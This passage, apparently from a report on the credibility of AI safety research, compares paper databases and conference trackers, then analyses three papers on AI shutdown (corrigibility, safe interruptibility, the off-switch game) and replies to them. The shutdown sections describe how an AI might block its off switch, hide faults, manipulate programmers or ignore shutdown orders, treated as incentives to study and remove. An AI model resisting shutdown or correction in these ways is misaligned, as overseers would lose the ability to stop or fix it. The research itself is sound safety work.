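Jacob Steinhardt, who had co-written *Concrete Problems*, commented on the day the database came out that it favoured organisations such as DeepMind and CHAI. His main example was a pair of papers from the same year, both with Dan Hendrycks as first author, on image classifiers that fail when a picture is blurred or otherwise distorted. The database included "AugMix" but not "Common Corruptions and Perturbations", which had four times as many citations and would have topped the 2019 ranking by a wide margin. Steinhardt thought the main difference was that "AugMix" had co-authors at DeepMind.

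He was most concerned about junior PhD students, whose work was easy to miss if they had no link to a safety organisation. He mentioned Aditi Raghunathan, whom he had worked with, and admitted he was biased in her favour. He also pointed to work from Zico Kolter's group at Carnegie Mellon on verification, proving that a neural network will behave correctly for a range of inputs.

Riedel accepted part of the criticism but said the bias favoured safety organisations in general. Small organisations might even have an advantage over large ones, because they were more likely to answer emails. Riedel and Deibel had no easy way to track unaffiliated researchers for the database. They had tried following citations from paper to paper, but this took too long and needed technical expertise that neither had.

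Riedel added the papers by Hendrycks, Wong and Cohen that Steinhardt had named, but expected to remove them at the next review because people would probably have written them even without any concern about transformative AI. Steinhardt replied that about half of the DeepMind papers should then go too, since they covered almost identical topics. Riedel agreed that most of them would go. By Riedel's test, the first version of the database gave DeepMind too much credit.

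Steinhardt also doubted the test. He thought most of the CHAI and DeepMind papers in the database would fail it, and that judging motivation tended to mean relying on an organisation's brand. He imagined a small group at MIRI working on verification and attracting little academic interest. The database would probably include that group's papers, but it might exclude similar work by Kolter's group because it was so successful that many other researchers took it up.

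This is a serious problem for anyone using the database to study credibility. Once mainstream researchers adopt a problem from the safety community, papers on it start to look as if somebody would have written them anyway, so they fail the test and are left out. Riedel saw the appeal of including early papers that had started an important line of research, but had no practical way to judge which ones had. In the meantime, Riedel preferred to treat similar papers consistently by leaving them all out, including the hypothetical ones from MIRI.

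### What citations measure

Steinhardt's example also shows how little a difference in citations may mean. The two papers shared a first author, a publication year and a general subject, but "Common Corruptions" had four times as many citations as "AugMix". A likely reason is that it provides a standard test, which other researchers cite whenever they use it, whereas "AugMix" provides one method among many. If two such similar papers can differ by a factor of four, the same difference between a CHAI paper and an OpenAI paper would be very weak evidence that where they appeared had an effect.

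The groups' best-known papers are even harder to compare because their subjects differ in size. The tracker found 457 papers on alignment training at the three conferences between 2019 and 2026, but only 27 on agent foundations, MIRI's main subject. If every paper in each category cited one founding work, the work on training would have about 17 times as many citations as the work on agent foundations, even if both were equally good and every relevant researcher had read them. Researchers in agent foundations also write many posts, which do not add to Google Scholar's totals.

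Some papers gain citations from people who do not work on safety. The clearest case is the 2017 paper in which OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on human comparisons, because OpenAI later used the same basic method for ChatGPT. Anyone who trains a language model with this method has a reason to cite the paper. Such citations show that the paper was useful, but not that readers cared about its purpose or cited it because NeurIPS accepted it. CHAI's first assistance-game paper also appeared at NeurIPS, but no company built a product of comparable size on it.

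A paper's age also affects its citation count, and dividing the count by age does not fully correct for this. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 9 safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS had taken place. A good safety paper from 2025 could therefore collect more citations in its first year than an equally good one from 2016 did in several years. Riedel and Deibel could not examine this because their software took only the current total from Google Scholar, without the dates of the citations.

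Publication dates can also mislead. Riedel and Deibel's rule dates "Cheating Death in Damascus" to 2020, but the paper could collect citations from 2017 onwards, so it would look unusually successful next to papers that were new in 2020. Readers can cite either the full preprint or the short conference version of "Logical Induction", so a count of only one would be too low.

A fairer test of venue would compare similar preprints on the same subject from the same year, some of which later appeared at a conference. Even then, reviewers may have accepted the better papers, which might have attracted more citations anyway.

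### The conference tracker

The tracker in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* avoids some of these problems by starting from conferences instead of organisations. Using titles and abstracts, a language model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 1.5 percent in 2023 and 8.3 percent in 2026.

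The tracker also records organisations' involvement in two ways. It lists a company as leading a paper only if the company's authors led the work, so one DeepMind researcher among several from a university is not enough. The broader count includes every paper that lists the organisation as an affiliation.

| Organisation | Papers it led | Papers with any affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers | 48 | not given |
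| Mila, an AI institute in Montreal | 46 | not given |
| Google DeepMind | 42 | 107 |
| OpenAI | 42 at most | 74 |
| Anthropic | 42 at most | 51 |
| CHAI | 42 at most | not given |

The upper limits come from the ranking, in which MATS, Mila and Google DeepMind are the top three. Mila's figure is probably too high, because the tracker counted more generously for organisations that are not companies. The tracker also missed an estimated 10 percent of affiliations.

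People from outside Google DeepMind led at least 65 of its 107 papers, which suggests that its researchers often work with people at universities or mentor them. Fractional counting would give DeepMind half or even all of the credit for many of these papers. How the companies rank against CHAI therefore depends heavily on what counts as an organisation's paper.

CHAI's position is also uncertain because the tracker's definition of safety seems to be much narrower than CHAI's own. The tracker lists only 57 safety papers in total for 2020 and 2021, whereas Russell listed 25 from CHAI alone between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. Many of CHAI's papers probably fell into another category, such as general capabilities or reliability, though CHAI could have written nearly half of the 57.

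About 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers had a confirmed link to a safety-focused organisation or funder. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had such a link, but in 2026 only 150 of the 954 that the tracker could check had one. Most of the growth therefore came from researchers outside the established safety organisations. CHAI had hoped for this when it chose mainstream conferences, but its papers may not have caused it, because the largest jump, from 101 papers in 2023 to 370 in 2024, came soon after ChatGPT made the behaviour of language models a practical concern for many more researchers.

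The new researchers took up some parts of the field more than others. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, accounts for 657 papers, or 28 percent. Scalable oversight, which includes debate, accounts for 164, and agent foundations for just over 1 percent of the total. The tracker excludes workshops, preprints, reports and forum posts, so these counts are a much better measure of what the main conferences accepted than of what safety researchers worked on.

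### Broader definitions and other methods

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a much wider definition. For 2019 to 2024, ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with an author in the United States, 21 percent of the world total. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, more than 150 times the number in Riedel and Deibel's main analysis. The American articles average 48.1 citations, compared with 35.5 for Chinese ones.

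ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* ranks Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the largest producers of AI safety articles, and Carnegie Mellon first for highly cited ones. Kolter's group is at Carnegie Mellon, which fits Steinhardt's complaint that a list of safety organisations misses influential research. But a ranking of whole universities and companies is of little use for comparing the four groups, because it does not separate CHAI from the rest of Berkeley, and MIRI is far too small to appear near the top.

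CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* uses a map that groups papers by their citations, and searches it for groups with many publications on robustness, interpretability or reward learning. This can reveal safety research by people outside safety organisations. Reward learning covers much of what CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind did, but none of the three areas covers MIRI's work on logic and decision theory. Forum posts with few formal citations would also be hard to place on the map.

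*How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety* counts publications on the companies' own websites, finding 59 posts from OpenAI since 2016, 86 from Anthropic since 2021 and 233 papers from DeepMind since 2023. A language model classified each as safety work or not from its title. The safety share rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, though the study suggests that Anthropic's product teams may simply have begun to publish more. The totals are not comparable because some count blog posts and others count papers. Titles are also weak evidence of what a paper contains.

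Newer databases also lack a settled way to treat forums. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of safety papers compiled with the help of a language model. The database's creator later began looking for a better way to include LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and related blogs, starting from an existing collection of alignment writing.

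## One problem in three venues: the machine that can be switched off

Between 2015 and 2017, researchers at MIRI, DeepMind and CHAI published papers on whether an AI system would let people stop it. They shared an old worry that a capable machine with almost any goal has a reason to protect itself, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it cannot finish its task once someone turns it off.

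*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), presented at an AAAI workshop, named the problem. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) treated it as a question about learning algorithms, and CHAI's *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treated it as a game between a person and a robot. Since the three papers share a problem, their differences probably come from where the researchers meant to publish or what they wanted to find out.

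| | "Corrigibility" | "Safely Interruptible Agents" | "The Off-Switch Game" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' organisations | MIRI and Oxford | DeepMind, Oxford and MIRI | CHAI (one author also at OpenAI) |
| Venue | AAAI workshop on AI and ethics, 2015 | UAI 2016 | AAAI workshop on AI, ethics and society, then IJCAI, both 2017 |
| Question | Can a designer remove every incentive to resist shutdown? | Can a machine learn its task without learning to avoid interruptions? | When would a machine choose to leave its off switch working? |
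| What the designer has to get right | The definition of shutting down | The reward for the task | The machine's initial beliefs about what people want |
| Typical terms | Utility function, incentive, successor agent | Policy, reward, convergence | Belief, rationality, value of information |
| Works cited | 8, none on reinforcement learning | 20, mostly on reinforcement learning | 13, including 3 from economics and management |

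### MIRI: combining two goals

Soares and colleagues called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Such a system would obey a shutdown button, would not deceive its programmers, would repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and would build only corrigible successors.

Soares and colleagues analysed a three-step model of an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written two utility functions, which give outcomes numerical scores. U_N scores the agent's normal work and may contain mistakes, while U_S rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues looked for a way to combine the two that met five conditions. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not prevent the press, should not cause it, should build only machines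 that also obey shutdown commands, and should otherwise maximise U_N.

The obvious approach is to use U_N until someone presses the button and U_S afterwards. But suppose the agent expects 10 from normal work and 2 from shutting down. It then gains by blocking the button or hiding its faults. If shutting down is worth 20, it gains by alarming the programmers until they press. Soares and colleagues proved that both problems arise, and then examined a repair called utility indifference, based on an idea of Armstrong's. It adds a correction to the shutdown score:

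f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press, a₁] − E[U_S | press, a₁]

Here a₁ is the agent's first action and E is the expected value. The correction adds back exactly the value the agent would lose by shutting down. Both cases are then worth the same to the agent, so it will not give up anything to make either one more likely.

This repair has two flaws. Suppose an agent writes the software for a fleet of building machines. It will leave out their shutdown code if that saves even a little effort, because the correction offsets even a heavy penalty under U_S.

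The other flaw is that the agent can gain by getting the button pressed when its luck is bad. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so that simply watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so normal work "given no press" is worth 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after tails as well, so it builds the arm. An agent that could not reach its own button might do something destructive after bad luck so that the programmers would press it.

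Soares and colleagues therefore left the problem "wide-open". They admitted that shutting down is hard to define, since a machine that stops halfway through a construction job could endanger people nearby. They also expected the eventual solution to look nothing like their framework. They wrote for readers who knew expected utility theory and were willing to think about machines more intelligent than people. Much of the argument is in plain language, such as their comparison of adding penalties for deception to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element.

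### DeepMind: learning despite interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong considered a machine that learns by trial and error. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Going out therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside. The designer wanted it to carry boxes, but it learned from the interruptions as if they were part of the job.

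To prevent this, Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. When someone presses the button, the robot follows separate instructions, such as to stop or back away from a cliff. A learning method is "safely interruptible" if the robot still ends up choosing the actions that would be best with no further interruptions.

Whether a method passes depends on a small detail of how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of values Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. After each step they move the old value towards a new estimate:

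- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a_next)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the best action available in s′, whatever the robot does there. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes, which the interruption may have forced on it. A robot using Sarsa therefore learns that places where people interrupt it are bad.

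Orseau and Armstrong give an example where this matters. With γ = 0.5, a robot that nobody interrupts can earn a total reward of 2 by moving to a second location. If interruptions there succeed at least half the time, the move is worth at most 1.75. Staying put is worth 1.8, so a robot that takes the interruptions into account never goes where a person could stop it. They proved that Q-learning avoids this problem and Sarsa does not, and they repaired Sarsa by having it learn from the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

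They then proved a similar result for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run the agent itself. They offered this result as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent machine would necessarily resist shutdown.

The guarantees cover only long-run behaviour. A robot that people interrupt too reliably at the start may never explore enough to learn its task, so the button must sometimes fail, though less and less often. In the proof for the idealised agent, the button can work with probability 1 − 1/log(t + 1) at step t. With natural logarithms, it would still fail about 7 percent of the time after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether every learning method could be made safe in this way. They were unsure about policy-search methods, for example, the family that includes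 the algorithm OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT.

Most importantly, they assumed that the designer had written a correct reward function. Soares and colleagues wanted a shutdown button because designers might get the reward function wrong.

Orseau and Armstrong wrote for reinforcement learning researchers, and a reader who does not know Q-learning will get little from most of the paper. The "big red button" in the abstract was easier to understand, and newspapers used it. MIRI's *New Paper: Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) announced the work to MIRI's readers as research on "error-tolerant agent designs". Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Interruptibility* (2017) called Orseau and Armstrong's paper groundbreaking and described its subject as one part of corrigibility, seen from a machine learning perspective.

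### CHAI: a reason to wait

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions under which a machine would prefer to keep its off switch working, rather than ways to make it indifferent to the switch. In their model, a small assistance game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows whether U is positive or negative, but the robot has only probabilities.

The robot has three options. It can act without asking, which is worth E[U] on average, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait. A rational person allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative, so the outcome is worth U or 0, whichever is larger. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, the same is true of the averages:

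E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the robot waits, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot gains 3 by leaving the switch alone, even though it was already fairly confident that the action was good.

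This depends on the person judging well. Let the person make the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e.

At e = 0.3 this equals 4, and the advantage disappears. If the person makes mistakes more often than that, the robot does better by acting without permission.

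The same arithmetic works for other levels of confidence. If the action is good with probability p, where p is at least 0.5, waiting is worth 10p − 10e and acting is worth 20p − 10, so waiting is better only when e is less than 1 − p. When the stakes are equal, the robot defers only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 99 percent sure defers only if the person errs less than 1 percent of the time.

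Instead of a fixed error rate, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the Boltzmann model from CHAI's other papers, so people make more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction).

The slope measures how quickly the person becomes more willing to allow the action as U rises, and a correction is any case where the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot waits for the person's decision when it is uncertain and the person is discerning, but not when it is confident and the person is erratic. Sometimes it shouldn't wait. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger a large red off switch.

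Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because it gives the robot a stronger reason to wait but makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admitted that their game has a single round and that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. They left this possibility and the effects of a wrong model for later work.

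The paper is the easiest of the three for an outsider to follow. It begins with Alan Turing's 1951 remark about turning off the power "at strategic moments" and connects its main result to a standard theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off. It also compares the robot to an employee whose contract can't cover every situation, an idea economists know well. Its accessibility suits IJCAI, whose audience works on all kinds of AI.

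### Replies to the off-switch result

The strongest objection is that the designer may give the robot the wrong beliefs. Carey (2017) raised it, with MIRI's support, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for the assistance game. In one of Carey's examples, an action is worth 2 − 52θ to a person, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot use 2 + 52θ instead.

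If θ is 1, the person loses 50 from the action. The faulty robot does not know θ, but its formula values the action at either 2 or 54, so it expects to gain 28 on average. When the person orders it to shut down, it can only interpret the order as a mistake, because the action looks good to it for either value of θ, and it carries on. This happens in 5 percent of cases and lowers the average result by 2.5. Since the person can never gain more than 2, no way of giving orders makes the robot worth using.

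Carey then tried some repairs. If programmers force the robot to obey the shutdown command whatever it calculates, the person can get an average of 0.9. But the robot will avoid the place where the button works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound robot shut down at once. A simple version of utility indifference works if avoiding the button costs the robot something, but fails if avoiding it brings even the slightest benefit. Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on a small module that programmers could check rigorously, so that it would work despite large mistakes elsewhere.

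The numbers are invented, so they show that such a failure is possible but not how likely it is. Showing that it is possible is enough for Carey's argument, because people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong. Carey accepted the theorem on its own assumptions and thought that a system with a reliable shutdown module could probably be described as an assistance game. The reply came out as a preprint in 2017 and appeared at the AIES conference in 2018.

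CHAI's researchers knew that misspecification was a problem. Smitha Milli and others presented "Should Robots be Obedient?" at the same IJCAI as the off-switch paper. They suggested that a robot should follow orders for a trial period and check whether its model of the person predicts those orders. If the model does badly, the robot should keep obeying. Carey answered with the example of a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one because its programmers gave both the same label. It predicts the orders perfectly, so it passes the test and then takes the bad action every time.

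Another objection concerns a robot that has finished learning. The robot defers because the person may know something it does not, and this reason weakens as it learns. In the worked example, a robot that is 99.9 percent sure will defer only to someone who errs less than once in a thousand decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves proved that a completely certain robot will not defer to anyone who might err. This objection appeared on Arbital, a website with many articles on alignment, as the "problem of fully updated deference".

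Soares and colleagues had made a similar point before CHAI existed. They imagined programmers who tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to learn what satisfies them. The machine might be uncertain whether stimulants or opiates work better, which it could settle by experiment. But it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it would not be uncertain about whether the programmers had given it the wrong goal.

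If the robot's knowledge is complete and correct, it is not obvious that it should obey a mistaken order, as the toddler in the car shows. The danger is a robot that is certain but wrong. CHAI conceded this in 2020, when Russell called the off-switch result a partial solution because a robot with a misspecified prior (its initial set of probabilities) could come to believe that it knew people's preferences perfectly, and then resist shutdown. He still thought the paper had "taken a bite out of" the problem by clarifying which assumptions mattered. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a CHAI preprint by Critch and Krueger (2020), cited Carey for the point that badly specified uncertainty can leave a machine incorrigible.

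Other replies extended the model. Wangberg, Boors and colleagues, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), allowed any pattern of beliefs and human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. Springer published the paper, which grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of a series that volunteers ran with MIRI's support. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person can see everything the robot sees. The robot may then know that an action is good when the person, lacking the same information, would stop it, so even a robot helping a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown.

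*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers a robot that can't learn enough about a person's goal by watching them. Suppose the person has one of two goals, which the robot initially considers equally likely. Only one action is best for the first goal, while that action and another are equally good for the second. If the robot sees the shared action, it can be only two-thirds sure of the first goal, however reliable the person is, because someone with the second goal would take that action half the time. This limit arises because the person acts as if the robot weren't there.

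### Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem

Critch's theorem began as a conjecture at MIRI and went through peer review while he was at CHAI, so readers can compare one result in two settings. It concerns the prisoner's dilemma rather than shutdown, and the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. In the dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

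The program FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. When two FairBots meet, each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s, resolves this. It states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and the programs cooperate.

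However, this argument lets the programs search for proofs of any length. A real program would have to stop after proofs of, say, k symbols, and the proof it needed might be longer. Critch (2016) solved this problem with a version of the theorem that accounts for proof length. Let p(k) be a statement that depends on k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose the system can prove that, for all large k, any proof of p(k) with at most f(k) symbols would make p(k) true. If f grows fast enough, the system can then prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. FairBots with large enough limits therefore cooperate.

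Earlier researchers got programs to cooperate by having each one check that the other was an exact copy, so a trivial change in the code would prevent cooperation. Critch's programs need only a proof about what the opponent does, so they can cooperate with programs written quite differently.

Critch posted the preprint on 12 February 2016 and had revised it twice by the end of March. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the article online on 2 April 2019, more than three years after the first version. "The Off-Switch Game" appeared at IJCAI about nine months after its preprint.

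Judging by the abstracts, the central claims hardly changed, but Critch presented them differently. In the preprint, he claimed "powerful implications" for the game theory of agents that write proofs about themselves and one another. The abstract of *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem* (2019) begins with two numbered theorems, the first of which applies to systems such as theorem provers and formal verification software. Programs that "out-perform" the usual equilibria became an example of the second theorem.

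Critch's blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* reframes the result as a proof that programs with limited resources still show "weird Löbian behavior". Critch suspected that the same behaviour might appear in reasoning systems that do not use formal logic. This speculation would interest alignment researchers more than the exact growth rate of f, but reviewers at a logic journal could check only the theorem.

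Logicians have since used the work. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes Critch's approach as one solution to the difficulties that Löb's theorem causes for self-trusting agents, and offers as a complement logics in which the theorem does not apply. It is hard to say whether journal publication mattered here, because the preprint had been available for years.

### How much the venue explains

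The venue probably explains much of what each paper assumes. Orseau and Armstrong could expect people at UAI to know the standard learning algorithms, so they used most of their space for proofs about them. Soares and colleagues spent more than two of their ten pages on the problem before introducing a model. The workshop may also explain why they could publish an account of failed solutions. Their six theorems were as formal as many conference papers require, but reviewers at a selective conference would probably have been less interested in them because they mostly showed what would go wrong.

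It does not explain how openly the authors discussed risk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues began their IJCAI paper with Turing's anxiety about intelligent machines. Orseau and Armstrong mentioned superintelligent agents in their introduction and cited Bostrom and "Corrigibility". Reviewers at both conferences accepted these passages alongside results they could check.

The assumptions about what a designer gets right differ mainly because the authors had different aims. MIRI's researchers wanted protection against mistakes in the goal itself, and MIRI's undated research proposal *Corrigibility in AI systems* said that existing tools in AI were inadequate for this. Orseau was interested in how learning agents behave, and the most natural question about such an agent is whether interruptions will distort what it learns. CHAI wanted to show that uncertainty about human preferences would improve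 AI in general, so deriving deference from this uncertainty, without any special rule, was a success for its programme.

Armstrong's part in two of the papers weakly supports this reading. He co-wrote "Corrigibility", which allows for a flawed goal and finds no solution. He also co-wrote the UAI paper, which assumes a correct reward and solves that narrower problem. The narrower problem was easier, which may have made it more suitable for UAI. But Armstrong also had a different co-author on that paper, so the change may have had nothing to do with the conference.

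Carey's reply is better evidence. It kept MIRI's concern with programmers' mistakes but expressed that concern in CHAI's mathematics, with a reward function, a hidden parameter and explicit probabilities, and AIES accepted the paper. MIRI's questions could therefore pass peer review in a form that reviewers recognised, even when the answer was mostly negative. AIES is a more specialised conference than IJCAI, and its reviewers were probably more interested in the subject.

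Other researchers used MIRI's "Corrigibility" even though MIRI published it at a workshop. Orseau and Armstrong built on it within 18 months, and CHAI took the shutdown problem from it. At another AAAI workshop in January 2026, Nayebi (2026), a researcher at Carnegie Mellon, restated the paper's five conditions as the definition of corrigibility.

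## What funders and machine learning researchers thought of the work

Citations show that researchers used a paper, but not what they thought of it. Open Philanthropy, which funded CHAI, MIRI and OpenAI, explained its opinions in unusual detail. In 2016 it judged CHAI mostly by the people involved and MIRI mostly by its papers.

### The bet on CHAI

Open Philanthropy's grant created CHAI, so the centre had no record to review, and the funder relied on its opinion of Russell instead. It knew of no other mainstream academic of his seniority who was as focused on the risks of advanced AI, and it considered him an effective communicator with a good reputation throughout the field.

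Open Philanthropy also wanted an academic centre for its own sake. A centre would make it easier for researchers curious about AI safety to discuss the subject, learn about it and perhaps make a career of it. If it was well funded and at a major university, it might also secure the subject's place within machine learning. Open Philanthropy was studying how donors had built academic fields, and its impression was that successful efforts very often included new centres.

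Credibility was therefore both a reason for the grant and one of its aims. Russell had earned his through a textbook and a long academic career before CHAI submitted anything to a conference. If CHAI's papers were later well received, it was partly because of his reputation.

When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy forecast a 50 percent chance that, two years later, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation. The forecast required both, so Open Philanthropy was presumably more confident about the reputation alone. It renewed its support in 2021 with $11,955,246 over five years, a little more than twice the first grant. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, the money was to expand CHAI's research and its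 training of students.

### Five results from MIRI

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's existing record hard to assess because few people had the right background. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results of the previous 18 months and received five. Four were about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that take too long to prove, and the fifth was about how a program can reason about programs like itself.

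Each of the four papers had two readers from among Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, wanted the outside reviewers to judge whether the arguments were sound, how new and difficult the results were, and what they added to the understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. He asked the advisers whether the work advanced MIRI's own agenda and whether more of it would reduce the risks of AI. His colleague Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Afterwards the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

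The five results were not quite MIRI's best by academic standards. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what an extra researcher would add. It also wanted to avoid older work that Christiano might have helped with. MIRI had put forward "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", which appeared at UAI that year, but Open Philanthropy left it out.

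In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) published the forecasts he had made before the reviews. He thought the UAI paper was more likely to impress outsiders than any of the four papers in the table below that he gave probabilities for.

| Result | Form at the time | Soares's forecast for outside reviews (bad / middling / good) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
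| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Conference paper, 2015 | 25% / 65% / 10% | Impressive work that few people could do |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Preprint | 20% / 60% / 20% | Apparently correct, but of doubtful use |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Preprint | 35% / 57% / 8% | Little new, with gaps in the proofs |
| "Optimal Predictors" | Unpublished draft | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |
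| Logical induction | Unpublished result | None | Seen only by Dewey and Christiano |

The reviewers as a whole found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy's advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They thought a supervised student would have achieved much more.

The only result that had already passed peer review received the most favorable outside review. This fits the idea that conference papers are more credible, but one paper is very little evidence, and the reviewer praised the work itself.

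### What the reviewers praised and disliked

The peer-reviewed paper, by MIRI's Benja Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar, is about programs that update themselves. Such a program should check that a new version is safe before installing it, and the new version must be able to check the one after that. But Gödel proved that a consistent, sufficiently strong logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so the program can't simply prove that everything it proves is true.

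Fallenstein and Kumar used a series of assumptions, each adding one more "inaccessible cardinal", an infinite set so large that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove it exists. A program that assumes n + 1 of these cardinals can accept as true whatever follows from assuming n. It can therefore approve a successor that assumes one fewer, which can approve another, until no cardinals are left. Fallenstein and Kumar built this in HOL, a computer system for writing and checking proofs.

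Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers* (2016) contains the full responses. The outside reviewer of the HOL paper estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer called the paper exceptionally well written and an important milestone, but noted that nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program.

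The two advisers who read it were less enthusiastic about its relevance. One called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. This adviser thought the problem would probably never arise, because they expected advanced AI to rely on rules of thumb and use formal logic only when it helped. The second adviser thought the work was about as promising as other safety proposals. It had passed peer review and required rare skills, but this did not persuade either adviser that it would matter.

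"Inductive Coherence" gives an algorithm that estimates the probability of a mathematical statement in stages, and the estimate eventually settles down. One outside reviewer pointed out that the running time is doubly exponential in the stage number, n. If it grew as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, stage 5 would take about 4 billion steps and stage 6 about 18 billion billion. Anyone who had to act on an early estimate would also not know how close it was to its final value.

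An adviser made a similar objection in terms of safety. The paper's standard would allow a system to treat an unproved claim as certain, as long as more computation would eventually correct it. The adviser thought such a system could be dangerous in the meantime, while one that never detected certain patterns could be quite safe if its uncertainty was well calibrated. The adviser preferred research such as double Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning tends to overestimate how good situations are, which might amount to overconfidence in a reasoning system. Double Q-learning corrects this in systems that people use.

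The outside reviewer who had complained about the running time had also looked quickly at two or three other MIRI papers. "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities", the reviewer wrote, while expressing enthusiasm for the general area. The reviewer worked on a related subject, decision-making with limited computing power, and might have been an ally. The adviser found "Inductive Coherence" significantly better written than the average conference paper they reviewed, so bad writing does not explain the criticism either.

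The paper on delays received the harshest response. It considers a forecaster who predicts the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. If the nth result arrives eⁿ steps late, the forecaster has seen only 13 results after a million steps, which may be too few to tell good prediction methods from bad ones. MIRI's researchers showed that the forecaster could still do well eventually if one of the available methods was the best possible and the penalty for errors had a convenient mathematical form.

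One outside reviewer found several mistakes in the proof of a lemma that the main theorem depends on, but suspected that MIRI could repair it with considerable effort. The reviewer also thought the approach was close to "self-defeating", because the problem exists only for reasoners with limited computing power and the solution assumes unlimited power. The other reviewer was not convinced that all the arguments were rigorous and thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two.

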